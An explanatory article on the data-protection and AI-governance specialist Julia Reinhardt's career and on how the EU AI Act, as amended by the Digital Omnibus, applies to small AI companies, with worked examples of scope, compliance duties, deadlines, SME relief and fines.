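# Julia Reinhardt on the EU AI Act and small AI companies

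## Julia Reinhardt's career and the laws she worked on

Julia Reinhardt is a German specialist in data protection and artificial intelligence (AI) governance. She began her career as a diplomat and took part in the negotiations that led to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. She later advised technology companies around San Francisco on European rules, then spent about four years, on grants from three institutions, studying how start-ups and small businesses can meet EU requirements for AI. Most of those requirements are now in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Since April 2024 she has been head of public policy for Germany at NVIDIA, the American company whose chips are used to train and run much of the world's AI.

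Almost all public information about Julia Reinhardt's career comes from short biographies on the websites of foundations, a university and conference organisers. A few are in the first person, so she presumably wrote them. The biographies list her posts in the same order but differ on some dates.

### Diplomatic service and the GDPR

Julia Reinhardt was a diplomat from 2002 to 2015, with assignments in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco, according to Stiftung Mercator's fellowship page *Julia Reinhardt*. Two other biographies give the length of her service as fifteen years. One is Atlantik-Brücke's *Julia Reinhardt*, a profile from an association for German-American relations, and the other is Rise of AI's *Julia Reinhardt*, a speaker page for a German AI conference, written in the first person. None of the biographies explains the two-year difference. She may have served until 2017, which would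 be fifteen years after 2002, because MIT Technology Review's *Julia Reinhardt*, a speaker page from 2021, states that she had been consulting in the Bay Area for four years, so since about 2017. But Mercator has her consulting from 2015 onwards, so the end of her service is best given as 2015 or a little later.

According to Atlantik-Brücke, Reinhardt worked as a diplomat on technology policy, the coordination of the German government's EU policy, foreign and security policy, and crisis management in the Middle East. In her last post, on the American West Coast, she built up contacts with Silicon Valley companies and served as Germany's media spokesperson. RegHorizon's speaker biography, *Julia Reinhardt*, adds that she has degrees in European studies from Osnabrück and in international relations from Sciences Po in Paris.

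RegHorizon and MIT Technology Review both state that she "worked in EU negotiations on GDPR". Mercator says she took part in the first drafting of the EU's new privacy policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then each amend the proposal and negotiate until they agree on one text. For the GDPR, this took from January 2012 to December 2015. A German diplomat would normally join the process on the Council's side, where officials from every member state go through the text article by article. Mercator's sentence could mean that she did her drafting work in San Francisco, but Berlin seems more likely, given her experience in coordinating EU policy. The biographies don't specify which articles she dealt with or how senior she was, so they support calling her a participant in the negotiations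 but not an author of the law.

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, and requires organisations to have a legal ground for using it, such as the person's consent or a contract that requires it. Organisations must tell people what they do with their data and keep no more than they need for their purpose. People can demand a copy, a correction or, in many cases, deletion. National authorities enforce the law with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law also applies to companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) counts the GDPR among the laws that made the EU a global leader in digital regulation, and describes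 the AI Act as a continuation of that tradition.

### Consulting, Mozilla and trustworthy AI

Reinhardt advised technology companies and non-profits in the Bay Area on European technology regulation, and start-ups on the GDPR in particular. A software company in California may have to comply with the GDPR if it handles the data of people in Europe. Reinhardt also earned the CIPP/E, a qualification in European privacy law from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and by the time of her research at Viadrina she held a certificate in auditing algorithms and autonomous systems.

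Her first grant-funded post was as a Fellow in Residence with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, where she examined what European approaches to AI could and could not offer Silicon Valley. The exact dates are uncertain. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News* (2021) lists one of her conference talks under news from current fellows and awardees for March and April 2021. In her Rise of AI biography, she gives a total of four years of funding from Mozilla, Mercator and the European New School of Digital Studies. The last of these grants ended in March 2024, so the first probably began around spring 2020, unless there were long breaks between them. By summer 2022 she had moved on to Mercator.

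The subject of the Mozilla fellowship was "trustworthy AI", a term that has served both as an ethical ideal and as a forerunner of legislation. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of academics, company representatives and campaigners that the European Commission appointed in 2018. In guidelines published in April 2019, the group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy and good data management, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, but several of the requirements, including human oversight and data quality, later became legal duties for risky systems under the AI Act. The Mozilla Foundation adopted the term with a slightly different definition: AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", with attention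 to accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. To meet this definition, a small company has to build a decent system and also show others that it has done so, which takes documents, tests and staff time.

### Two German fellowships and the AI Act

From August 2022 to July 2023, Reinhardt was a Senior Fellow at Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, with a project called "AI-Governance – From Principles to Practice". From 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2024, she held a fellowship at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). According to the school's *Reinvent digital future*, her academic host was Philipp Hacker, who holds its chair for law and ethics of the digital society, and she worked from AI Campus Berlin. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation funded the fellowship programme. Both projects dealt with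 putting AI rules into practice, and the second focused on the coming AI Act in small companies.

The GDPR gives rights to people whose data an organisation uses. The AI Act instead builds on European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to check products such as toys and lifts before selling them, and it sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. The idea of risk tiers came partly from Germany, where the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst helped to develop a "risk pyramid" as co-chair of the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government. The University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst gives interview on the AI Act* (2024) describes the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

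The Act bans the practices in its top tier, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier is high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses, and the tier also includes AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. A company may sell a high-risk system only after a conformity assessment, a check (often the company's own) that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Systems in the third tier mainly carry disclosure duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or watching a deepfake. The Act requires very little of other systems, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover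 general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many smaller companies build their products.

A company's duties depend on its role as well as on the tier. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses the system in its work. Suppose a start-up writes software that ranks job applicants, and a hotel chain buys it to choose receptionists. The start-up is the provider and bears most of the duties, including the conformity assessment. The hotel chain is the deployer and has fewer duties, such as following the instructions for use and putting a competent person in charge of oversight. If the start-up also uses the software to choose its own staff, it is both provider and deployer. Like the GDPR, the Act also covers companies based outside the EU. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*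 says that the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its adoption is usually dated to the spring of 2024, when the Parliament (in March) and the Council (in May) voted for the final text, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives June 2024, the month of the formal signature. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have been starting in stages since then. Set beside Reinhardt's posts, the dates look like this:

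| Period | Reinhardt's post | The laws in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2015 or a little later | German diplomatic service | GDPR: proposal January 2012, agreement December 2015 |
| From 2015 or about 2017 | Consultant in the Bay Area | GDPR applies from May 2018 |
| About 2020 to 2022 | Mozilla Fellow in Residence | AI Act: Commission's proposal, April 2021 |
| August 2022 to July 2023 | Senior Fellow, Stiftung Mercator | Council's position December 2022, Parliament's June 2023 |
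| October 2023 to March 2024 | Fellow, European New School | Political agreement December 2023, Parliament's vote March 2024 |
| Since April 2024 | NVIDIA | Council's approval May 2024, entry into force August 2024 |

All of her grant-funded research came before the Act took effect, and most of it before the text was final. The draft changed a lot in those years. For instance, the Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. At Viadrina she interviewed AI engineers about implementing the Act. They could describe what they expected, feared or were preparing for, but nobody yet had experience of complying with it. This is still largely true of the strictest duties, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

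### NVIDIA

Reinhardt joined NVIDIA in April 2024, directly after the Viadrina fellowship. Atlantik-Brücke describes her job as keeping in touch, from Berlin, with federal and state politicians, think tanks and associations. Germany keeps a public register of those who lobby its parliament and government. The entry for NVIDIA's German subsidiary of 19 August 2026, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), names Reinhardt and the managing director, Ludwig von Reiche, as the two people who lobby for it directly. The entry doesn't give her job title, but it is reasonable to infer that she is still head of public policy.

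NVIDIA's lobbying operation in Germany is small. For the financial year to January 2026, the company declared spending of between €200,001 and €210,000 and the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff. NVIDIA says the work consists of explaining its technology, and the changes it considers necessary in the conditions for its business, to the Chancellery, ministries and members of parliament, and holding discussion events for them.

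From 24 May 2024 to 3 November 2025, NVIDIA's declared subjects in the register included Germany's implementation of the AI Act (Lobbyregister, *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). In a single sentence, the company said it supported a swift implementation that would help the single market and take account of AI's capacity for innovation. This is too general to show what NVIDIA wanted from any particular rule. By August 2026, the only specific bill on its list was a revision of the energy efficiency law, which matters to data centres, although EU legislation remained among its 19 broader fields of interest.

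The date of a statement by Reinhardt on the AI Act matters because since April 2024 she has spoken as an employee of a company that earns more when more organisations buy AI and has a stake in how Europe regulates it. In October 2026 the company and the German government signed a declaration of intent to develop AI models for factories and robotics, La Rocco reported in *"Invest in Germany"-Summit*, though no role of Reinhardt's in it is on record. The company's interests are a reason to look for a second source when she speaks about the costs of regulation or the benefits of adopting AI, but they don't make her statements wrong and are not evidence about her motives.

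Her earlier work also had commercial ties. In a second Rise of AI biography, *Julia Reinhardt*, she describes the Viadrina research as current and invites readers to hire her for advice on the GDPR and the upcoming AI Act. Someone who sells compliance advice also has an interest in the rules, though a much smaller one than a chipmaker's. The page's heading introduces her as NVIDIA's head of public policy, but the text beneath it dates from before she took that job.

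## European rules in Silicon Valley

Julia Reinhardt's Mozilla research on European approaches to trustworthy AI also asked how American businesses and campaigners could use them. In the abstract of a talk for DEF CON, a hacker conference held online in August 2020, she wrote that she wanted to find out how the EU expert group's ethics guidelines would affect American businesses, how useful those businesses found them, and what activists thought of them (Reinhardt, 2020). She also asked whether the guidelines would follow the same path as the GDPR. She dated her Mozilla fellowship from April 2020 to April 2021, though Mozilla's newsletter for May and June 2021 still included her among its current fellows.

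It would have been hard for the guidelines to match the GDPR's effect, because no authority could fine a company in Palo Alto for ignoring them. They could still have had an effect if a European customer asked for them in a contract, or if a company expected them to become law and prepared early. Reinhardt allowed for this, and for the possibility that nothing would happen. She also looked at Article 25 of the GDPR, which was already binding. It requires organisations to build data protection into a product from the start and to set the defaults so that the product uses only the data it needs.

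In early 2019 Google argued in a white paper that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough for AI in the vast majority of cases, according to Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. The same article reports that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, worried about industry influence over Europe's AI policy. By February 2022 companies had been asking for more guidance and for regulation, the policy researcher Jessica Newman said in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's interview *Artificial Intelligence*. This is weak evidence that they supported the European rules, since a company can call for regulation in general and still oppose any particular rule.

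### What Reinhardt published and said

Reinhardt's DEF CON abstract mentions a paper, and Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News May 2021 June 2021* (2021) lists an explainer on the draft AI Act that she wrote with another fellow, Maximilian Gahntz. Neither text seems readily available today, so the fellowship's findings are unknown.

She also contributed to a Mozilla submission to the European Commission in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Mozilla (2020) thanked her and seven other fellows without saying who had worked on what, so the submission shows Mozilla's position, not necessarily hers. Mozilla asked the Commission to explain how, when and by whom risk would be assessed, and to consider moratoriums so that it would not rely on risk ratings alone. It also suggested public registers of the AI that governments use, human rights assessments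 at the design stage, and a way for people harmed by an AI system to contest the result. The final Act includes versions of the first two suggestions, with a public database of high-risk systems and a requirement that some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights.

The best record of Reinhardt's own views from the fellowship is European Data Portal's *A non-EU perspective on EU regulatory activity*, a summary of an online talk she gave on 31 March 2021. She said that European rules have wide effects because people in the EU make up a large part of American companies' customers. She also said that fear of breaking the rules had led some American companies to change their products or withdraw them from Europe. She considered communication between the EU and the United States vital to keep products and services moving. The organisers' summary contains no company names or figures, but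 well-known examples include the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, which blocked readers in Europe from their websites when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

During this period, Reinhardt also discussed the GDPR's impact on Silicon Valley and the coming AI rules with Dutta, in *What do GDPR and AI regulations mean for Silicon Valley*. On the podcast What the Dev, she discussed what the draft AI Act meant for American businesses and consumers. The published descriptions of both give the topics but not her opinions. For the conferences EmTech Digital and RegHorizon, only her speaker biographies are available.

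In 2018 Reinhardt coordinated public affairs for SEC2SV, an event that brought European start-ups and officials to Silicon Valley, and she signed a summary of its three-hour workshop on the GDPR. The 48 participants included privacy lawyers and data protection staff from technology companies. She reports in Mind the Bridge's *GDPR and Beyond* that many industry leaders said they had given GDPR rights to all their users worldwide, for practical reasons. Participants also complained that business customers now preferred large, mature suppliers, and that this strengthened monopolies and hurt smaller providers that did not fully comply. These were the impressions of people who chose to attend a privacy workshop a few months after the law took effect, so they can't show how common either response was.

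### How the two laws reach a Californian company

Article 3 of the GDPR covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU, as well as foreign ones that serve people there, even free of charge, or track their behaviour. Citizenship makes no difference, so an American tourist in Rome counts as a person in the EU, while an Italian living in San Francisco usually doesn't. A foreign company must intend to serve people in the EU, and having a website they can open is not enough. Regulators look for signs of intent such as prices in euros, a European language that the company wouldn't otherwise need, or advertising aimed at a European country.

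The AI Act instead applies based on where the product is sold or used. Article 2 covers foreign providers that place an AI system on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers that never sell a system in Europe if its output, such as a score or a recommendation, is used in the EU. Without the rule on output, a European bank could avoid the Act by sending its loan applications to a contractor in Texas that assesses them with an AI system. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that a provider is not covered when a customer forwards a result to Europe without the provider's knowledge. Article 2 doesn't contain the word "intended", so some doubt remains.

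Enforcement is harder when a company has no presence in Europe. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, a face recognition company in New York, a total of more than €90 million. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it and has largely ignored the fines. The rules are easier to enforce against most companies, because they want to keep European customers, who have legal duties of their own. Under the AI Act, non-EU providers of high-risk systems must also appoint a representative in the EU, and importers must check that the provider has done the conformity assessment.

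### Three choices for a small company

An imaginary company in Oakland has 25 employees and sells software that marks written English tests. American colleges use the marks to decide whom to admit.

At first the company has only American customers. If it later advertises the test in French and charges for it in euros, it is offering a service to people in France, and the GDPR applies to their data. The AI Act may not apply yet, because the college uses the mark in the United States. But the student reads the mark in Lyon, and the Act doesn't define "used", so a cautious lawyer would not rule out that the Act applies.

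Next, a Dutch university buys a licence, so the company has now placed its software on the EU market. AI that evaluates students or decides on admissions is on the Act's high-risk list, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The Act would still apply if the company kept the software in Oakland, marked the Dutch tests there and emailed back the results, because the university would use the output in the EU.

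The company can bring the software up to the European standard for everyone, make a separate European edition, or leave the European market. Leaving makes sense if complying costs more than the European business earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $120,000 a year. If European customers bring in $200,000 after the cost of serving them, the company should stay. If they bring in $60,000, it should probably leave, unless it expects to grow there. For a large competitor with the same software and a hundred European customers, $120,000 would be a minor expense, which is one reason fixed compliance costs favour big companies.

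If the company stays, it has to compare the cost of running two versions with the cost of giving American customers the European one. Nobody would object to better records of how the software reached a mark, so the company may as well keep them everywhere. But the European version also requires human oversight. A member of staff must be able to understand a mark and overrule it, and the university has to assign someone to do so. American colleges may have bought the software precisely to save that person's time. The company will probably use one model and one set of technical documents for all customers, and provide extra oversight features and support only in Europe.

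### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules become global standards without any treaty. She attributes the effect partly to the EU's large market, which companies don't want to lose, its strict rules, and its authorities' ability to enforce them. Because the rules protect consumers, who won't move abroad when a company does, a company can't escape the rules by moving its offices. It must also be cheaper or easier for the company to make one product for the whole world than a special one for Europe. Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies choose to follow the EU's rules everywhere, and de jure when foreign governments copy the rules into their own law.

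The Bipartisan Policy Center's podcast *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares this to the "California effect" in environmental rules. Carmakers found it easier to build cars to California's emission limits than to make a dirtier version for other states.

The GDPR had both kinds of effect, though not everywhere. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide in 2018, and Brazil passed a similar privacy law that year. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which took them outside the GDPR.

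Many people expected the AI Act to spread as well. Mark Surman of Mozilla, quoted in Gahntz's *How to Make Sure the EU AI Act Delivers on Its Promise*, hoped in 2022 that its benefits would "ripple to other continents and countries". Bradford gave a technical reason in a Bloomberg podcast, transcribed in Metacast's *The EU Is Leading The Charge On AI Regulation*: a company that wanted to offer the same AI product in the United States outside the European rules would have to retrain the model without the European data, which is often unappealing. This is a good argument about rules on how a model is made, but it is weaker for the high-risk rules, because much of what they require is documentation, monitoring and human oversight, which a company can provide for one market only.

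Legal advice to employers, at least, favours country-by-country compliance. Fisher Phillips' *What US Employers Need to Know About AI Hiring Bias Laws* warns American companies against using the same AI recruiting tool in all their subsidiaries without adapting it, and tells them to check the rules in each jurisdiction. It is still unknown what companies will do, since the high-risk duties don't start until 2027.

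The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply with them. Since a company usually sells the same model in Europe and America, a safety test it runs for the EU covers its American users too. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the code existed, and were already doing part of what it sets out. Meta refused to sign. Its licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, also withheld them from developers based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. So even with models, a large company may choose to withdraw partly from the EU.

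Governments have copied the EU's AI rules less than Bradford's theory would suggest. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's high-risk tier. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, then postponed it. According to Fisher Phillips, the United Kingdom decided not to mirror the AI Act and amended its existing data protection law instead.

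The American government has become hostile to such rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. This makes it riskier for a state to copy EU rules, but the Oakland company still has its duties to a Dutch university.

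In late 2025 the Commission also proposed softening the AI Act by postponing duties under it. Mondaq's *Employers Set to Benefit from Proposed Changes to EU AI Act* reports that the proposal would also make governments rather than companies responsible for encouraging AI literacy. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for relief, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Postponing the law makes it a less attractive model for foreign legislators.

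European and American rules have continued to influence each other. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That December the EU's negotiators agreed on a similar kind of threshold for the AI Act, at a tenth of Biden's figure. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in September California adopted a law on the most powerful models that uses Biden's figure. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the European code does.

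American campaigners can use the European rules even where no American law copies them. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, so a novelist in Ohio who suspects that a company used pirated books can read that summary.

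## How a small AI company can comply with the AI Act

Stiftung Mercator says Julia Reinhardt's fellowship there aims to help ensure that Europe's AI rules work in practice "rather than ending up as paper tigers". In her Rise of AI biography, she writes that start-ups and small businesses should be able to implement the rules "so they actually have the societal impact that we hope for". She seems to have accepted the purpose of the rules and focused on how to put them into practice. According to an older version of that biography, she looked at small AI companies around the world and what they could do to prepare.

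Reinhardt's conclusions don't seem to be public. There is no readily available article, talk or interview in German or English, either from her fellowships or from her time at NVIDIA, in which she discusses the final Act's technical standards, its sandboxes or the cost of complying with it. NVIDIA's German subsidiary had not submitted any written opinions on specific bills by August 2026, according to its Lobbyregister entry. But the law is now much more definite than when she left Viadrina, and other researchers have studied how small companies cope with it.

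### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose that the start-up whose software helps a hotel chain choose receptionists has three employees and a turnover of €2 million a year.

Annex III of the AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics. Ranking applicants by how well they would do a job is profiling, so the software is high-risk even if the hotel chain makes every final decision itself. The start-up may well have built it on another company's language model, but the start-up is the provider because it sells the finished system under its own name. The model's developer only has to give the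 start-up documentation on what the model can and can't do.

Article 9 requires risk management for as long as the system is in use. The start-up has to work out how the software could harm people, reduce those risks and test whether the measures work. For instance, a model trained on past hiring decisions may mark down applicants with gaps in their CVs, which would hurt many mothers. The start-up also has to consider foreseeable misuse. If a busy hotel manager reads only the top ten applications, someone ranked eleventh by mistake loses the chance to be considered.

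Under Article 10, the training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The start-up must also check for bias. Suppose it runs 1,000 old applications through the software, half from men and half from women, and the software puts 150 of the men and 90 of the women in the top group. The rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, so women reach the top group at 60% of the men's rate. American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The AI Act sets no such threshold, so the start-up has to choose one and be able to defend it.

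Testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability is harder, because the GDPR normally forbids companies to use such data. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only under strict safeguards and when other data isn't enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this exception to deployers such as the hotel chain. It also lets providers rely on the exception now, while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

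The technical documentation (Article 11) describes the software's purpose, design, data, test results and oversight. It should allow an authority to judge whether the software complies. The start-up must also write instructions for the hotel chain and make sure the software keeps logs.

Human oversight (Article 14) depends partly on design, because the hotel chain's recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking or stop the software. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and a single score out of 100 probably encourages it. The start-up could display the reasons for each score, or have the recruiter open a few low-ranked applications before settling on a shortlist, though the Act requires neither. The hotel chain must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

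The start-up also needs a quality management system (Article 17), meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data handling and complaints. Once this is all in place, the start-up can do the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside body to do the assessment. The three employees check their procedures, documentation and development process against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. They then register the company and the software in a public EU database (Article 49). After that they can sell the software, but they must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. If they later change the software substantially, they must repeat the assessment.

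### The deadlines after the Digital Omnibus

Older guides give August 2026 as the deadline for these duties. The Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. The main dates for the start-up are:

| Date | Rules that apply from then | Effect on the hiring start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy | It may not sell software that reads candidates' emotions in video interviews |
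| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models | The developer of its language model owes it documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties | A chatbot that interviews candidates must make clear that it is a machine |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses | All the duties described above |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products | None |

A small company that makes image software has an earlier deadline. The Act's new ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and it does not exempt small providers.

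The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission wanted to pass this task to governments, but the final text leaves it with companies and only requires them to take measures to support their staff's learning.

Small companies had asked for more time. Sifted reported that in summer 2025 the Swedish founder Johannes Schildt got close to 30 industry leaders to support a letter calling for a pause. Schildt's business partner Julia Elf said that start-ups might lack the resources to comply and that investors might avoid European companies. That autumn, Sebastiano Toffaletti made a narrower case for delay in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, on behalf of an association of small digital companies. Toffaletti supported the Act's goals but pointed out that the technical standards,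 sandboxes, national authorities and guidance were not ready.

The EU's legislators largely accepted this argument. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they admit that the late arrival of standards and authorities had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Standards matter a lot to a company without a legal department because they can turn a requirement of the Act, such as "sufficiently representative" data, into a list of checks. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is also legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

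The Act also includes a grace period. If the start-up lawfully sells its software for the first time before the deadline, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This helps makers of products that stay the same for years, but a start-up that rebuilds its software around a new language model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly. The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush products out in late 2027, even though the law is meant to make products safer.

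### Relief for small companies, and fines

The Act has several kinds of relief for SMEs, and they vary a lot in how much they would help this start-up.

- **Documentation:** SMEs can give the required technical information in a simplified form. The start-up still has to do the tests that it writes about.
- **Quality management:** The original Act let only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, set up a simplified system. The Omnibus extends this to all SMEs, so the start-up won't lose the benefit when it hires a tenth employee.
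- **Fees:** Conformity assessment fees must be proportionate to an SME's size and needs, as the Future of Life Institute explains on its website about the Act. This is worth nothing to the hiring start-up, which does its own assessment and pays no fee. It could help a small maker of medical devices.
- **Sandboxes:** SMEs get priority in national regulatory sandboxes, normally free of charge. If the start-up follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't receive a fine under the Act for what it does there, though it remains liable for damage to others.

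The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to open a sandbox at EU level, again with priority for SMEs. It is for systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. At a turnover of €2 million, the start-up could be fined at most €60,000. Under the rule for large companies, its maximum would be €15 million, or seven and a half years' turnover. For using a banned practice, the limits are €35 million or 7%, so the start-up's maximum would be €140,000. The GDPR has no such rule for small companies, so the theoretical maximum for misusing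 applicants' data is still €20 million, although authorities have to keep fines proportionate.

### Evidence on the burden

Estimates of the cost differ mainly in whether they include the quality management system. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. In the study behind that estimate, Andrea Renda and colleagues put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Setting one up would cost the hiring start-up roughly 10% to 17% of a year's turnover. That figure is probably too high for a three-person company with a simplified system, but nobody has good figures yet because the duties haven't started.

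Even the lower figure is more than three times the start-up's maximum fine. If fines were the only sanction, ignoring the Act could be cheaper than complying, and the rules might well have little effect on small companies. But authorities can also order a company to take its software off the market, which would put a start-up with one product out of business. Customers add pressure too, since a hotel chain's lawyers will probably ask for the declaration of conformity before signing a contract.

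Estimates also differ on how many small companies face these costs. In December 2022, appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, and several AI associations published a survey of 113 European AI start-ups about the draft law. A third expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would. Half thought the Act would slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. Start-ups worried about the law were probably more likely to answer, and the draft lacked the final version's exemptions, so the survey is mostly of historical interest.

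Classifying actual products avoids some of these problems. In 2023 appliedAI reviewed 106 uses of AI in companies and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. A company whose use is unclear has to pay for legal advice just to find out whether the strict duties apply. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later classified 628 German AI start-ups and warned that the added complexity could hinder their growth. It was part of a programme funded by the state of Bavaria to support smaller companies. A classification can show how many companies fall into each tier, but not what compliance will cost them or whether they can afford it.

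Philipp Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups, associations and civil society groups from across Europe. Hacker had been Reinhardt's host at Viadrina, though nothing indicates that she took part. The researchers concluded in a white paper that companies struggled most where the AI Act overlapped with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, and that the Act itself was not the main obstacle. SMEs often found it hard to tell which rules applied to them. The Omnibus deals with part of the overlap by moving most of the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law.

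Fifteen interviews can identify a problem but are too few to show how common it is. The German AI industry's association supported the study, according to KI Bundesverband's *Veröffentlichung der Studie “Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025). This makes the finding somewhat more believable, because an industry group would presumably have welcomed the conclusion that the Act itself was the problem.

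For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations about the technical standards, paying particular attention to start-ups and SMEs. Their interviewees included Mistral and Helsing, two of Europe's best-funded AI companies, whose experience may differ a lot from that of a company with three employees. Fraunhofer SIT (2026), a German IT security research institute, studied young companies specifically. It reports that EU technology laws largely ignore a company's size, even though start-ups are short of money, staff and time and their investors want them to reach the market fast.

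### Whether duties should depend on size

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, thinks it should have done more for small companies. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Brighteye, he says that the lower fees, simpler templates and special advice channels help but don't fundamentally change the burden. He would have preferred a tiered system that exempted companies below a certain turnover from certain duties. He also has doubts about the sandboxes, because working with an authority could slow a company down just as it starts developing its product. The Omnibus makes some duties lighter for SMEs, but it doesn't exempt them from the high-risk rules as a whole.

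Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, and the venture investor Sten Tamkivi (2025) reject the claim that AI rules are what holds start-ups back, calling it a red herring spread by big technology companies and their associations. They argue that Europe should instead cut the bureaucracy start-ups face when they expand across the single market. A company that expands from Tallinn to Munich, for instance, has to deal with a second set of company, tax and employment laws. Tamkivi's view carries some weight because, as a start-up investor and early Skype executive, he has little reason to defend rules that would hurt start-ups.

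These two positions are largely compatible. Uuk and Tamkivi were writing while experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the strictest parts of that code concern a handful of very large developers. Mazzini was discussing the Act's burden on small companies. National bureaucracy could be the bigger problem for most start-ups, while the high-risk duties are still too heavy for the few that sell hiring or credit software.

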